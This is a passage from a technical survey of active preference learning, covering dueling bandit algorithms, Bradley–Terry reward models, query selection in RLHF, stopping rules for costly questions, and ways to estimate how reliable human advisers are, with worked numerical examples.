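For K options and T rounds, Wu and Liu prove that regret is at most of order K² log T, assuming that no two options are exactly tied. If there is a Condorcet winner, and in most practical cases without one, they improve this to

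K log T + K² log log T

Ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 instead of 1,400 for ten options and a million rounds. The improvement is possible because an option that isn't a winner becomes the lead in only about log T rounds, so it has few chances to face even weaker options.

In their main experiment, Wu and Liu simulated comparisons between methods of ranking search results, using preference rates from a Microsoft dataset. They ran the simulation 500 times on each of two sets of five ranking methods. In the set with a Condorcet winner, Double Thompson Sampling had much lower regret than earlier algorithms, including one whose regret is the lowest possible in the long run. The other set had three Copeland winners, and Double Thompson Sampling lost some reward by switching among them. A version that breaks ties by expected regret had less than a tenth of the regret of CCB, an upper-bound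 algorithm. Its regret was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 13 percent of the mean, compared with almost 200 percent for its closest competitor.

### How long the method keeps asking

Suppose a customer has preferred A to B in 6 of 10 comparisons. The belief is Beta(7, 5), and the chance that the customer truly prefers A (would choose it more than half the time) equals the chance of at most 6 heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin:

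1,486 / 2,048 ≈ 0.73

With 12 wins to 8, the share of wins is the same but the chance rises to 0.81.

If these are the only two options, the method compares A with B only when its two sets of draws disagree. If the chance that A is preferred is P, they disagree with probability 2P(1 − P). The table also shows the most that further answers could be worth over the next 1,000 requests, which is the average regret the assistant would avoid by learning the exact preference rate now instead of always using A.

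| Wins for A and B | Chance that A is truly preferred | Chance that the next round compares A with B | Most that answers could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 125 |
| 6 and 4 | 73% | 40% | 24 |
| 12 and 8 | 81% | 31% | 11 |
| 60 and 40 | 98% | 4% | 0.4 |

When the method compares A with itself, it has in effect stopped asking. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe such a round as abstaining from more information and committing to the option. In practice, the assistant would send one reply. But the method never accounts for the burden of a query. If that burden is 0.5 per comparison, the assistant should stop asking for good after 60 wins to 40, because even perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.4. Double Thompson Sampling would still ask in about one of every 22 rounds, whether 1,000 requests remained or ten.

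Many other dueling bandit algorithms do stop. They look for the best option until the chance of a mistake is at most 1/T, then use that option for the remaining rounds. A mistake adds at most T to the regret, so mistakes add at most 1 to the expected regret. This works if comparisons lose nothing. With 1,000 requests, the assistant would have to be 99.9 percent sure, which takes about 240 comparisons if A wins 60 percent of them. At a loss of 0.5 each, these comparisons would lose 120 in total, but using B for every request would lose only 100.

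### Why separate beliefs stop working

Double Thompson Sampling keeps a separate belief for each pair of options, so it needs 45 beliefs for ten options and 4,950 for 100. Comparing A with B and B with C doesn't change its belief about A against C. The method is manageable for a short, fixed list of options that people can compare many times. But a language model can write a new reply to every request, and the same two replies are rarely compared twice, so almost every pair would stay at Beta(1, 1) or move one step to Beta(2, 1).

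One alternative is to keep a single Beta belief for each option, as the dueling bandit method Self-Sparring does. Ten options then need only ten beliefs, but a win over a strong option adds the same 1 to the count as a win over a weak one. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) later extended Self-Sparring to MDPs.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, takes the strength of the opponent into account. It gives each option i a score s(i) and sets

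P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the model predicts that people will prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, B to C 73 percent, and A to C 88 percent. An answer about one pair therefore helps to predict answers about other pairs. Separate beliefs about each pair can represent a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, but this model can't.

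The posterior is no longer a set of Beta distributions. Let θ be the chance that a person prefers A to B, and φ the chance that they prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that they prefer A to C is

θφ / [θφ + (1 − θ)(1 − φ)]

If someone prefers A to C, Bayes' rule multiplies the joint belief about θ and φ by this fraction. An ordinary Beta update only changes an exponent, but the denominator here contains both unknowns. The result is therefore not a Beta density for either one, and the beliefs about θ and φ now depend on each other. Two running counts per pair can't represent this joint belief.

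Systems therefore usually approximate the posterior. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable scores and centers a normal distribution on them. This distribution is narrower where the posterior falls more steeply. Thompson sampling can then draw scores from it.

*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to improve a language model's answers to a single problem. The method draws a score for each candidate answer, compares the candidates with the highest draws, and has the model write new candidates based on the strongest ones. The same model judges the comparisons, so nobody has to label anything. It sees each pair in both orders, and the method discards the verdict if it changes with the order. On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, accuracy reached 94 percent, at least 20 points above the best alternative. This gain comes from the whole procedure,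 including the repeated rewriting, so it doesn't show how much the choice of comparisons contributed. Karlekar and colleagues warn that the method will amplify any systematic bias in the judge.

### Three aims that call for different questions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, typically with Bradley–Terry scores, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the text, so it can also score answers nobody has compared.

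The most useful comparisons depend on the system's aim. Suppose reply A is clearly the best of three, and B and C are almost equally good. A system that only has to find the best reply doesn't need to rank B and C. A system that needs an accurate reward model may have to ask mostly about B and C. A system training a policy needs accurate scores for the replies the policy is likely to write next, which may include none of the three.

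Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, pursue an accurate reward model, which they define as one that predicts the preferred answer in every pair. For each pair, their method estimates the difference between the two scores and a confidence interval around it. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|

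For example, one pair might have an estimated difference of 2 with a half-width of 1.5, and another a difference of 0.2 with a half-width of 0.6. A method based only on uncertainty would choose the first pair, although its interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and the preferred answer is already clear. Zhao and Jun's method subtracts the size of the difference from the half-width, which gives −0.5 and 0.4, so it chooses the second pair, which is nearly tied. It can stop once every value is negative.

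They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose d unrelated pairs all have a score difference of 1, except one with a small difference ε. Up to constants and logarithms, a method that uses only uncertainty needs d/ε² labels, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

Zhao and Jun also tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which people had already chosen between pairs of answers. The method revealed 50 of these labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, its reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately than the reward models from five alternative methods given the same number of labels. Each reward model then picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The new method did better on average than every alternative, although some of the differences could be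 due to chance. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a method that draws scores from a Laplace approximation and takes the answer with the highest score. It then picks a rival by a weighted sum of two measures. One favors strong answers, which helps find the best one, and the other favors answers whose chance of winning is most uncertain, which helps improve the reward model.

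PairRM, a model trained to predict people's choices, labeled the comparisons in place of a human annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model was 59.7 percent accurate with equal weights and 56.1 percent accurate when the system compared random pairs. After 3,500, it was 63.5 percent accurate with all the weight on strong rivals and 54.9 percent accurate with random pairs. The new method was more accurate with 1,400 labels than random selection was with 3,500. But the larger experiment was a single run with a different test set, and random selection did worse with more labels, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

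### Choosing comparisons while training a policy

Novoseller and colleagues extended posterior sampling to preferences over whole sequences of actions. Their method draws two MDPs from the posterior, finds the best policy for each, and asks a person which of the two resulting sequences they prefer. One answer covers many actions, so the system must infer which actions led to the preference. Novoseller and colleagues aim for low regret and contrast this with using as few queries as possible. Minimizing queries makes sense when simulations are easy to run and only the person's time is scarce, but they assume that trying out a policy is as burdensome as asking about it.

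*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) compares two sequences, one from a newly sampled policy and one from an older policy. The new policy explores, while the older one is a reasonable standard for comparison. Feng and Fu prove that regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, but they report no experiments, so they don't measure whether the method saves labels.

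*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic rules for choosing comparisons can explore inefficiently. It proposes asking about the uncertain differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Of these rules, this one is closest to the value of information, because it ignores uncertainty that would not affect what the policy does. The proof covers only a bandit problem without varying prompts.

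Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot try out many policies before anyone answers a question. The robot draws a reward function from a normal distribution, trains a policy for it and records a run of that policy next to a run of a reference policy. When it has collected enough pairs of runs, it selects the questions by D-optimal design, a method from statistics that favors comparisons covering many different features. Each pair is represented by a vector x of the differences between its two runs, and the method keeps a matrix

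V = λI + (sum of xxᵀ over the questions asked)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. It repeatedly adds the question that most increases the determinant of V.

For example, suppose an assistant has eight pairs of replies. Seven pairs differ only in length and one differs only in politeness, each by 1 unit. With λ = 1, asking about each pair once gives a determinant of (1 + 7) × (1 + 1) = 16. Three questions about length and three about politeness also give 4 × 4 = 16, so the method stops after six questions instead of eight. The method may repeat a pair, and here it asks about the politeness pair three times.

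Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that balances a pole on a cart, and they used the simulator's reward function to generate the answers. In ten runs, the method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true rewards, and it needed far fewer queries than versions that asked about every pair. It collects its questions in batches, so several people can answer at once. The saving isn't guaranteed, because in the worst case, keeping regret to the order of √T takes a number of queries proportional to T.

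The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. Their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of RLHF with 200,000 labels collected in advance. It updates the reward model and the language model as each set of choices arrives, and uses a neural network that represents its own uncertainty to select comparisons for the information they provide. It also adds a small positive amount to each reward signal. The tenfold saving comes from all these changes together, so better questions may account for only part of it. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving with a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

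### Questions that people can answer

People often find near-ties the hardest pairs to judge. If customers prefer A to B 51 percent of the time, a system needs about 6,800 comparisons to be 95 percent sure that A is better, and choosing wrongly would lose only 0.01 per request. A system that has to settle every pair before it stops can therefore keep asking about one near-tie for a very long time.

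*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) distinguishes two reasons why an answer can be hard to predict. The robot may not know what the person wants, or the person may not have a clear preference. Only the first kind of uncertainty makes a question worth asking. The paper's method picks the question with the highest information gain:

(robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences)

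Suppose the robot can ask either of two questions, and for each it thinks both answers are equally likely, so its uncertainty about each answer is 1 bit. For the first question, it knows the person is indifferent and will answer at random. Knowing the person's preferences would not help predict the answer, so the gain is 0. For the second, it knows the person strongly prefers one option and will choose it 90 percent of the time, but it doesn't know which one. Knowing the preference would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the gain is 0.53 bits. A rule that picks the comparison closest to 50–50 would rank the two questions equally.

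In simulations and a user study, the method learned from fewer answers than earlier methods, and people found its questions easier. However, it depends on an accurate model of how people answer, including how their errors differ.

### Stopping when a question costs too much

*Asking Easy Questions* also includes a rule that the robot stops asking when no question has an information gain greater than its cost. On average, another answer to the same question provides less information as the robot learns more, so a rejected question is unlikely to become worthwhile later.

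*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested this rule with simulated users in four environments, including a driving task and several robot tasks. The tests assigned a lower cost to questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, because a person can probably interpret such comparisons more easily. In every environment, the rule stopped when the total information gained minus the total cost was close to its maximum.

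That result doesn't show that the rule stops at the right time for the person. Information gain is measured in bits, so the cost must be too, and the cost used in the experiment was not based on the value of anyone's time. Its general level came from simulating 100 users and finding the point at which further questions had little effect on what the robot had learned.

The number of bits an answer provides can also be a poor guide to whether it will affect a decision. Suppose a customer has compared A and B 100 times. One more answer provides about 0.007 bits about the preference rate whether the result so far is 50 wins each or 90 wins to 10 for A, so a stopping rule based on bits treats the two cases alike. But after 50 wins each, knowing the preference rate exactly would be worth about 20 over the next 1,000 requests, in the same units as before. After 90 wins to 10, it would be worth almost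 nothing, because A is clearly the better choice.

Information gain, unlike the reward from the next answer alone, stays positive as long as the answer could reveal something. A system could therefore choose the next question by information gain, and limit its spending to the most that further answers could add in reward.

The time and effort needed to answer may also depend on the form of the question. *QUIVER* chooses between a simple comparison and an indifference adjustment, in which a person says how much one feature would have to change to make two options equally good. The adjustment shows how strongly the person values that feature, as well as which option they prefer. The paper cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15 percent more time and effort than comparisons. An adjustment is then the better question if it provides at least 15 percent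 more information.

In tests with simulated decision-makers, 80 percent of the method's questions on an easy problem were comparisons, while 35 percent of its questions on a hard one were adjustments. On the hard problems, its final choices had about 25 percent lower regret than the alternatives' choices with the same total budget. That budget covered evaluating the options as well as asking questions, so the 25 percent figure doesn't measure how many questions the method saved.

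## How far to rely on the person who answers

Most of the calculations so far treat a person's answer as correct. But a reviewer can misread a conversation, and a customer can like one reply and click on the other. A system that asks for feedback therefore needs a belief about how often each adviser (a person who answers its queries) is right. This reverses the earlier question of how far a person trusts the machine.

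*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) divides a person's trustworthiness into whether they can do a task and whether they will. In its experiment, 54 people collected supermarket products in a simulated grid alongside artificial agents. Their trustworthiness depended mainly on their playing strategy and on how they weighed costs against benefits. A reviewer may likewise give a wrong answer because they don't know the right one or because a careful check takes too long. Training would help only with the first problem, but a count of right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish between the two.

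### A Beta belief about an adviser's accuracy

Suppose the assistant must send each difficult request to either the billing team or the technical team. It picks the right team 70 percent of the time without help, and a right choice earns a reward of 1. It can ask a reviewer first, which reduces its reward by 0.03. The company's records later show which team solved the problem, so the assistant can check the reviewer's answer and update Beta(a, b), its belief about the reviewer's accuracy, in the usual way.

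Following the reviewer earns a/(a+b) on average, and ignoring the reviewer earns 0.7. Before subtracting the query cost, an answer is therefore worth a/(a+b) − 0.7, or zero if that difference is negative.

| Belief about the reviewer | Mean accuracy | Value of an answer for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Beta(20, 10) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 | 0.20 |

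In the first two rows, an answer doesn't help with the current request, but under Beta(2, 1) it may still be worth requesting for what it reveals about the reviewer. With probability 2/3 the reviewer is right and the belief becomes Beta(3, 1). Each later answer then gives a net gain of 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. Given the 2/3 probability, the average gain is 0.013 per later request, which makes up for the penalty of asking the first question within three more requests. Under Beta(20, 10), the reviewer would have to be right eight times in a row before the benefit of an answer outweighed the penalty for asking.

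An adviser who is usually wrong can be useful too, because on a question with two possible answers the assistant can choose the other answer. But it has to be fairly sure that the adviser is usually wrong. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), which uses Beta beliefs for an agent's estimate of its own reliability, compares Beta(2, 3) with Beta(20, 30). Both have a mean of 0.4, but the chance that the true rate is above 0.5 is 31 percent for the wider belief and 8 percent for the narrower one.

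A single rate per adviser also ignores the subject of the question. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, replace the Beta counts with a regression that predicts from the question and the answer whether an adviser is right. Their advisers are language models, and the central model uses the advice only if

T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

where T is the highest estimated reliability among the answers, κ is the central model's accuracy alone, ρ is its accuracy with reliable advice, and δ is the accuracy it loses to bad advice. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a model that is right 70 percent of the time alone needs T to be at least 0.33. One that is right 85 percent of the time needs 0.67.

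On a set of harder benchmarks, one central model scored 66.5 percent alone. When the researchers replaced the advisers' answers with misleading ones, always consulting the advisers lowered the score to 50.6 percent, while the rule kept it at 68.6 percent by using advice on only 21 percent of questions. Checking the outcomes of about 170 questions, fewer than 1 percent of the total, gave clear gains. The rule protects against bad advice, but it doesn't reduce how often the model consults the advisers, because the estimate of T depends on the content of their answers and the model must get them before deciding whether to use them.

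### When nobody learns the truth

Now suppose the company's records don't show which team solved the problem. The assistant sees only whether the reviewer agrees with it. If the assistant is right with probability p, the reviewer with probability r, and their errors are independent, then

P(they agree) = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Swapping the two raters' accuracies, p and r, doesn't change how often they agree, so agreement can't show which rater is better. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give an example in which two raters agree 62 percent of the time and each says "yes" half the time. Accuracies of 80 and 70 percent fit these results exactly, and so do 90 and 65, or 65 and 90. More answers of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the agreement rate, but they wouldn't show which accuracies are right.

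If the assistant counted a reviewer's answer as right whenever it matched its own, it would underrate good reviewers. If the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, its estimate for a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time would settle at 74 percent. Even a perfect reviewer would reach only 80 percent, so the assistant could never rate a reviewer above itself.

People make a similar mistake. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had 46 people judge which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four simulated advisers. Each adviser was right about 80 or 60 percent of the time and, separately, agreed with the person about 80 or 60 percent of the time. People who never learned the right answers gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, whether or not those advisers were accurate. Among people who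 heard a tone after each of their own errors, accuracy affected the ratings more than agreement did.

An agreement is better evidence when the system has good reason to be sure of its own answer. Pescetelli and Yeung found that a simple model which weighted agreement by the person's confidence could partly tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, even when both agreed equally often. They suggest that someone who is 80 percent sure can give a disagreeing adviser a 20 percent chance of being right. That figure leaves out the adviser's record. If the adviser is known to be right 90 percent of the time, Bayes' rule gives

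0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

and the system should change its answer. All of this requires independent errors. An assistant that learned from a reviewer's past answers will share some of that reviewer's mistakes, and their agreement then proves little.

With preferences, there may be no outside record to check the answers against. If a customer who used to choose short replies starts choosing long ones, a system that still predicts short ones will treat the new choices as errors. It would lower its estimate of the customer's reliability and give the new answers less weight when they matter most for learning the new preference.

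### Evidence that separates error from a change of mind

The most direct remedy is to mix in check questions whose answers the system already knows, since each one updates the Beta belief properly. They take the adviser's time without helping with a real request, and a few of them still leave the adviser's reliability uncertain. Starting from Beta(1, 1), 16 right answers to 20 check questions give Beta(17, 5), with a standard deviation of 0.09. The check questions also have to be as hard as the real ones, and advisers who recognize them may answer them more carefully than usual.

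The system can also test a person's reliability by asking the same question twice. If a person's errors are independent each time, someone with accuracy r repeats their answer with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 82 percent at r = 0.9 and 58 percent at r = 0.7. A reviewer who misunderstands the refund policy will pass this test, because they make the same mistake each time.

Repeating a question is more useful for learning preferences, if the system keeps the order of the answers. Suppose a customer chooses reply A three times in January and reply B three times in March. A flat Beta prior becomes Beta(4, 4), as it would if the choices had alternated. But if the customer picks their favorite 90 percent of the time and switched favorites from A to B in February, the probability of this sequence is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, compared with 1/64, or about 0.016, if they chose at random.

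Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. Their answers can then be inconsistent even if they made no error and didn't change their minds. Removing very inconsistent annotators isn't a neutral fix, because in the paper's data it reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

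Asking several people helps when there is a fact to find. Suppose both possible answers are equally common, and define an adviser's edge as 2 × accuracy − 1. For two advisers with independent errors, 2 × agreement − 1 then equals the product of their edges. If Ann and Ben agree 62 percent of the time, Ann and Cleo 66 percent, and Ben and Cleo 74 percent, the three products are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.48. Ann's edge is

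√(0.24 × 0.32 / 0.48) = 0.4

so her accuracy is 70 percent. Ben's is 80 percent and Cleo's is 90 percent, and nobody had to reveal the truth.

Hanada and Futami show that three advisers are also enough when each has different error rates for "yes" and "no" cases. Two are enough if the system can split the cases into two groups, where "yes" is right more often in one group than in the other but each adviser's error rates are the same in both. Both results also require the assumption that at least one adviser does better than chance, because the answers would look the same if every label were reversed.

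*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from conflicting choices, assuming that every comparison has one true preference. For matters of taste, this approach can underrate people whose preferences are in the minority. If two customers like short replies and a third likes long ones, the third will seem unreliable, however consistent they are.

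*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard preference model treats all annotators alike, and that several studies add a reliability parameter β for each annotator. In the Bradley–Terry model, β multiplies the difference between two replies' scores, so choices alone can't separate β from the score difference. A person with β = 1 picks the better reply 88 percent of the time when the scores differ by 2, and so does a person with β = 2 when the scores differ by 1.

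Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that giving different people the same comparison reveals their relative reliability. If one person picks the better reply 73 percent of the time and another 88 percent, the second has twice the β of the first, provided they share tastes.

Their planner then chooses when to ask and whom, weighing each person's reliability against the price of asking. In a simulated vaccine trial, where medical tests stood in for people, it identified the best vaccine while using few expensive tests. But a policy that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more reward, so the benefit of knowing the best vaccine didn't make up for the cost of testing within the trial. The planner also assumes the reliabilities are known, which leaves open how to learn them while making decisions.

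### A list of reliability types

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, make the adviser's reliability part of the hidden state of a POMDP. The adviser suggests an action, and the agent treats the suggestion as evidence about both the situation and the adviser. An adviser with reliability λ suggests action x in state s with probability proportional to

e^(λ × Q(s, x))

where Q(s, x) is the total reward to expect after taking x. The agent gets these values by first solving the problem without any questions.

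The agent keeps a probability for each of five adviser types (λ = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) instead of a Beta distribution. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's example, three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3. The last column of the table adds the updated probabilities, starting from 20 percent for each type, after an adviser suggests the second-best action in a state that the agent knows.

| λ | Suggests the best action | Second-best | Worst | Belief after a second-best suggestion |
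|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 47% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 35% |
| 2 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | about 0 | under 0.01% |

The size of the adviser's mistake matters in this model, whereas a Beta belief would add 1 to the count of errors for any wrong action. If the adviser had suggested the worst action, the probability of random advice (λ = 0) would have risen to 76 percent instead of 47. Under this model, even good advisers sometimes make mistakes when two actions are almost equally good.

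Nobody has to tell the agent which action was right, because its own observations gradually show what state it is in. If those observations are poor, the agent again has trouble telling which action was right. The list is also limited to five levels of reliability. The lowest is random guessing, so unlike a Beta belief, whose mean can fall below 0.5, the list can't represent an adviser who is usually wrong.

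The agent can allow for change by assuming that the adviser switches type with probability t at each step, and that a switch is equally likely to be to any of the other types. With t = 0.05, the adviser has a 1.25 percent chance of switching to each of the other four types at each step. Without new suggestions, the agent's belief then drifts back towards 20 percent for each type.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard simulated problems, with simulated advisers. In Tag, the agent chases a moving target. In RockSample, it moves around a grid and collects samples of rocks whose quality it doesn't know. The table gives the average reward per trial when advice was free and arrived at every step.

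| Agent | Tag, adviser λ = 1 | Tag, adviser λ = 5 | RockSample, adviser λ = 1 | RockSample, adviser λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Naive (follows every suggestion) | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns λ | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

The naive agent did worse with a poor adviser than with none. The learning agent benefited even from poor advice, and did almost exactly as well as an agent that assumed the right λ from the start.

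### Paying for advice

In the next experiments, the agent got advice only if it took an explicit "ask" action. In Tag, asking uses up a turn while the target keeps moving. The designer can also add a penalty for asking, which reduces the agent's reward, and can cap the number of requests. With a cap, the visible state includes a counter that falls by 1 with each request, so the agent can plan to save its last question for when it matters.

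The table shows average rewards in Tag without a cap, with the number of questions per trial in brackets.

| Agent | Random adviser (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −10.8 | −10.8 | −10.8 | −10.8 | −10.8 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −12.0 (2.3) | −10.8 (1.7) | −9.9 (1.5) | −9.2 (1.3) | −9.0 (1.2) |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −15.0 (21.6) | −11.7 (9.2) | −9.4 (5.7) | −7.3 (3.5) | −7.1 (3.2) |
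| Learns λ, no drift | −11.3 (0.3) | −11.0 (5.3) | −9.1 (4.5) | −7.4 (3.2) | −7.1 (3.0) |
| Learns λ, t = 0.05 | −12.6 (5.8) | −11.1 (6.4) | −9.2 (4.5) | −7.4 (3.0) | −7.2 (2.8) |

The agent that wrongly assumed its adviser was good asked most often when the advice was worthless, probably because contradictory suggestions kept it uncertain about the target. The learning agent without drift soon stopped asking the random adviser. The version with drift kept trying that adviser again, which lowered its reward by a further 1.4 per trial. With advisers at λ = 0 and 1, both learning agents did worse than one that never asked, in some cases only slightly, so learning about an adviser itself reduced reward.

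Another test used an adviser that didn't fit the model, a simulated sensor that gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls. The learning agent with drift scored −7.4 and asked 3.1 questions per trial. It did a little better than the agent that assumed λ = 5, which asked 3.7.

In a smaller version of RockSample, each question reduced the agent's reward by 1. Neither learning agent ever asked, even when the adviser was excellent. The agent that assumed λ = 5 asked about 2.7 times per trial and earned 11.8 with the best adviser, compared with 10.2 for not asking. With a random adviser, it earned only 3.2.

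Asmar and Kochenderfer call the learning agents' restraint rational, which it may be for a single trial, but over many trials it looks too cautious. Suppose all five types are equally likely and one trial is enough to identify the adviser's type. Acting as the λ = 5 agent does in that trial would lose 1.7 on average, and finding a good adviser would gain an average of about 0.6 in each later trial. Three more trials would make up the loss.

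### Advisers who change or get tired

Asmar and Kochenderfer also changed the adviser's reliability during a run of Tag, without telling the agent. When advice was free and its quality fell, the agent that allowed for drift recovered quickly, while the other learning agent relied on its old belief for longer. With a cap of one question per trial, once the advice had become poor, both learning agents did worse than an agent that never asked. The agent that allowed for drift also forgot most of what one answer had taught it before it could ask again, because at t = 0.05 a belief returns almost to its average in about 33 steps, and a trial lasted about 32.

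The paper gives operator fatigue as a reason for modeling drift, and warns that too many requests could make later advice worse. But in its model, the adviser changes at the same rate whether or not the agent asks. The penalty for asking and the cap limit the number of questions, but neither represents the harm each question does to later advice.

Suppose, in the routing example, that fatigue lowers a reviewer's accuracy by 0.01 with every question in a day. If the assistant plans to follow ten more answers that day, asking now also lowers their total value by 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the question must add more than 0.13, instead of 0.03, to be worth asking. A reviewer who is currently right 80 percent of the time adds only 0.10, so the assistant should save the question for a less certain request. To estimate the effect of fatigue, the assistant would have to compare answers after busy and quiet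 periods, because if it asks all day, it sees only a tired reviewer's answers and may mistake fatigue for low ability.

Reviewers also improve with practice, but an assistant that has stopped asking them won't detect it. Letting its belief about a reviewer's reliability drift back to the average prompts a new question only if someone of average reliability is worth asking, which was not the case in the smaller RockSample problem.

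*Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of tracking changes in a partner's reliability. A simulated agent repeatedly chose one of ten partners and saw whether that partner succeeded, until it had 500 successes. The static Beta model counted all past results equally. A second version multiplied its counts of successes and failures by 0.8 before adding each new result, so its estimate rested on about the last five results. A hidden Markov model assumed that partners switched between unseen states with different success rates. The fourth method kept the static counts but dropped a partner whose results had clearly worsened.

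To detect this, the fourth method adds up

(result − average result so far + 0.05)

over a partner's history, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. It drops the partner when this sum falls more than 12 below its highest value. The table shows the share of failures when eight of the ten partners changed their behavior.

| Behavior of the changing partners | Static Beta | Discounted Beta | Hidden Markov model | Change detection |
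|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 38.3% | 32.5% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| The best partners turn bad | 61.5% | 60.0% | 60.3% | 58.8% |
| Good, bad, then good again | 23.2% | 21.5% | 24.5% | 23.7% |
| Regular alternation | 31.8% | 32.2% | 33.2% | 31.9% |
| Random switching | 30.6% | 32.7% | 31.8% | 30.6% |

Change detection had significantly fewer failures than the static model in nine of the 20 combinations of behavior and number of changing partners, and was never significantly worse. It did better than the discounted version in 13 combinations and worse in one, where most partners became good again. Discounting did worse than the static model under random switching because it reacted to changes that didn't last.

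These results apply only partly to human advisers. The simulated agent always learned immediately whether its partner had succeeded, and the detector catches sudden changes better than slow ones. After 100 answers at 90 percent accuracy, a fall to 20 percent would trigger it after about 20 more answers. A fall to 80 percent would usually not trigger it at all, because the running average falls to match the new results before the sum has dropped by 12. The detector could miss a reviewer's gradual fatigue for the same reason.

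The method also returns to a dropped partner only after it has dropped every partner, which makes little sense when a person just needs a rest. The assistant could instead pause its questions to that reviewer, widen its belief about them, and try a few check questions the next day.
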